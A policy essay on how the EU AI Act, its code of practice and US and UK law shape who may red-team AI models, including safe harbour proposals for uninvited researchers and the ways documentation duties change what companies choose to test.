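Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. It gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing but doesn't define it. Developers can use their own staff, outside testers or both.

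The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with effects that can spread widely. Crash-diet advice probably falls outside the definition, however many people receive it, because a far weaker model could write it. Companies can sign an official code of practice from July 2025 to help show that they comply. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to public health, which gives a conscientious developer a reason to consider eating disorders.

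The code goes further than the Act on who judges harm. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable despite an early search. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company decides whether they apply and a regulator checks afterwards.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

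The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and require the developer to give them access. The Commission then chooses the evaluator and sets the question, whereas the company does so in the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's experts might never see the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic if this exemption extends to models that only a company's staff use.

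### Researchers whom nobody invited

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the company that makes them. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which most companies' terms of use forbid. A company can close the account, and in the United States it might threaten to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither change fully protects AI researchers. The department's policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and studying a model's racist answers or diet advice may not count as "security research".

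Account closures are the more ordinary danger. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney while investigating whether it reproduced scenes from films. A researcher in that position can't finish the work or check whether the company has fixed the problem. Others who see this may choose a safer subject, which narrows the range of harms outsiders look for.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies offer two protections to researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would not sue these researchers. Under the technical one, they would not close the researchers' accounts, and would let an independent body such as a university vet researchers or hear appeals. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

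The strongest objection is that an attacker could pose as a researcher. A company can't tell why someone has asked for a weapon recipe a hundred times, and waiting for an appeal could be dangerous. Independent vetting in advance would address much of this concern, but it would favour people at well-known institutions over, say, a former patient who wants to test a diet chatbot at home. Companies could set looser rules for tests like hers, because her attempts would endanger nobody else.

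In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office concluded that researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban. If that is right, changing copyright law would help researchers less than protecting them from account closures and contract claims.

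The EU's code of practice contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find, if the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. This helps those who qualify, but it doesn't cover everyone with an account.

The state decides who may test AI models for some kinds of material. Creating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even when the purpose is to test a model's safeguards. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-protection charities, do this testing. Few people would want this work open to volunteers, so a law that names the testers seems the right approach.

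### Whether legal duties bring in new judges

A legal duty gives a red team a deadline and a penalty that managers can't ignore, which the testers in China often lacked. It also sets a fixed minimum, whereas the e-commerce company aimed to be the "second least" compliant. The EU requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which should raise that minimum as methods improve.

The same duty can encourage a company to test only what a regulator will check. Chinese lists of restricted terms are an extreme example, since a tester can comply with them without thinking about harm. The European and Californian rules leave more to judgement, but mostly judgement about catastrophes. A safety manager with money for one more test has a legal reason to spend it on testing for cyberattack risks, even if dangerous health advice hurts more people this year.

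Documentation duties may also discourage companies from testing for harms. Once a red team has recorded that the chatbot advises one dieter in fifty to eat dangerously little, the company can no longer claim ignorance in court, so a lawyer might prefer a narrower test. Legislators could counter this by treating a company that doesn't look for harms as severely as one that doesn't fix them. The EU's duty to identify risks partly does this.

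Laws widen the range of judges most when they take the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Commission's power to appoint experts does this, but only for the occasional investigation. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest social media platforms and search engines, which must give internal data to researchers approved by a national regulator. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right, so those who want internal data to study a model's effects still have to ask its developer.
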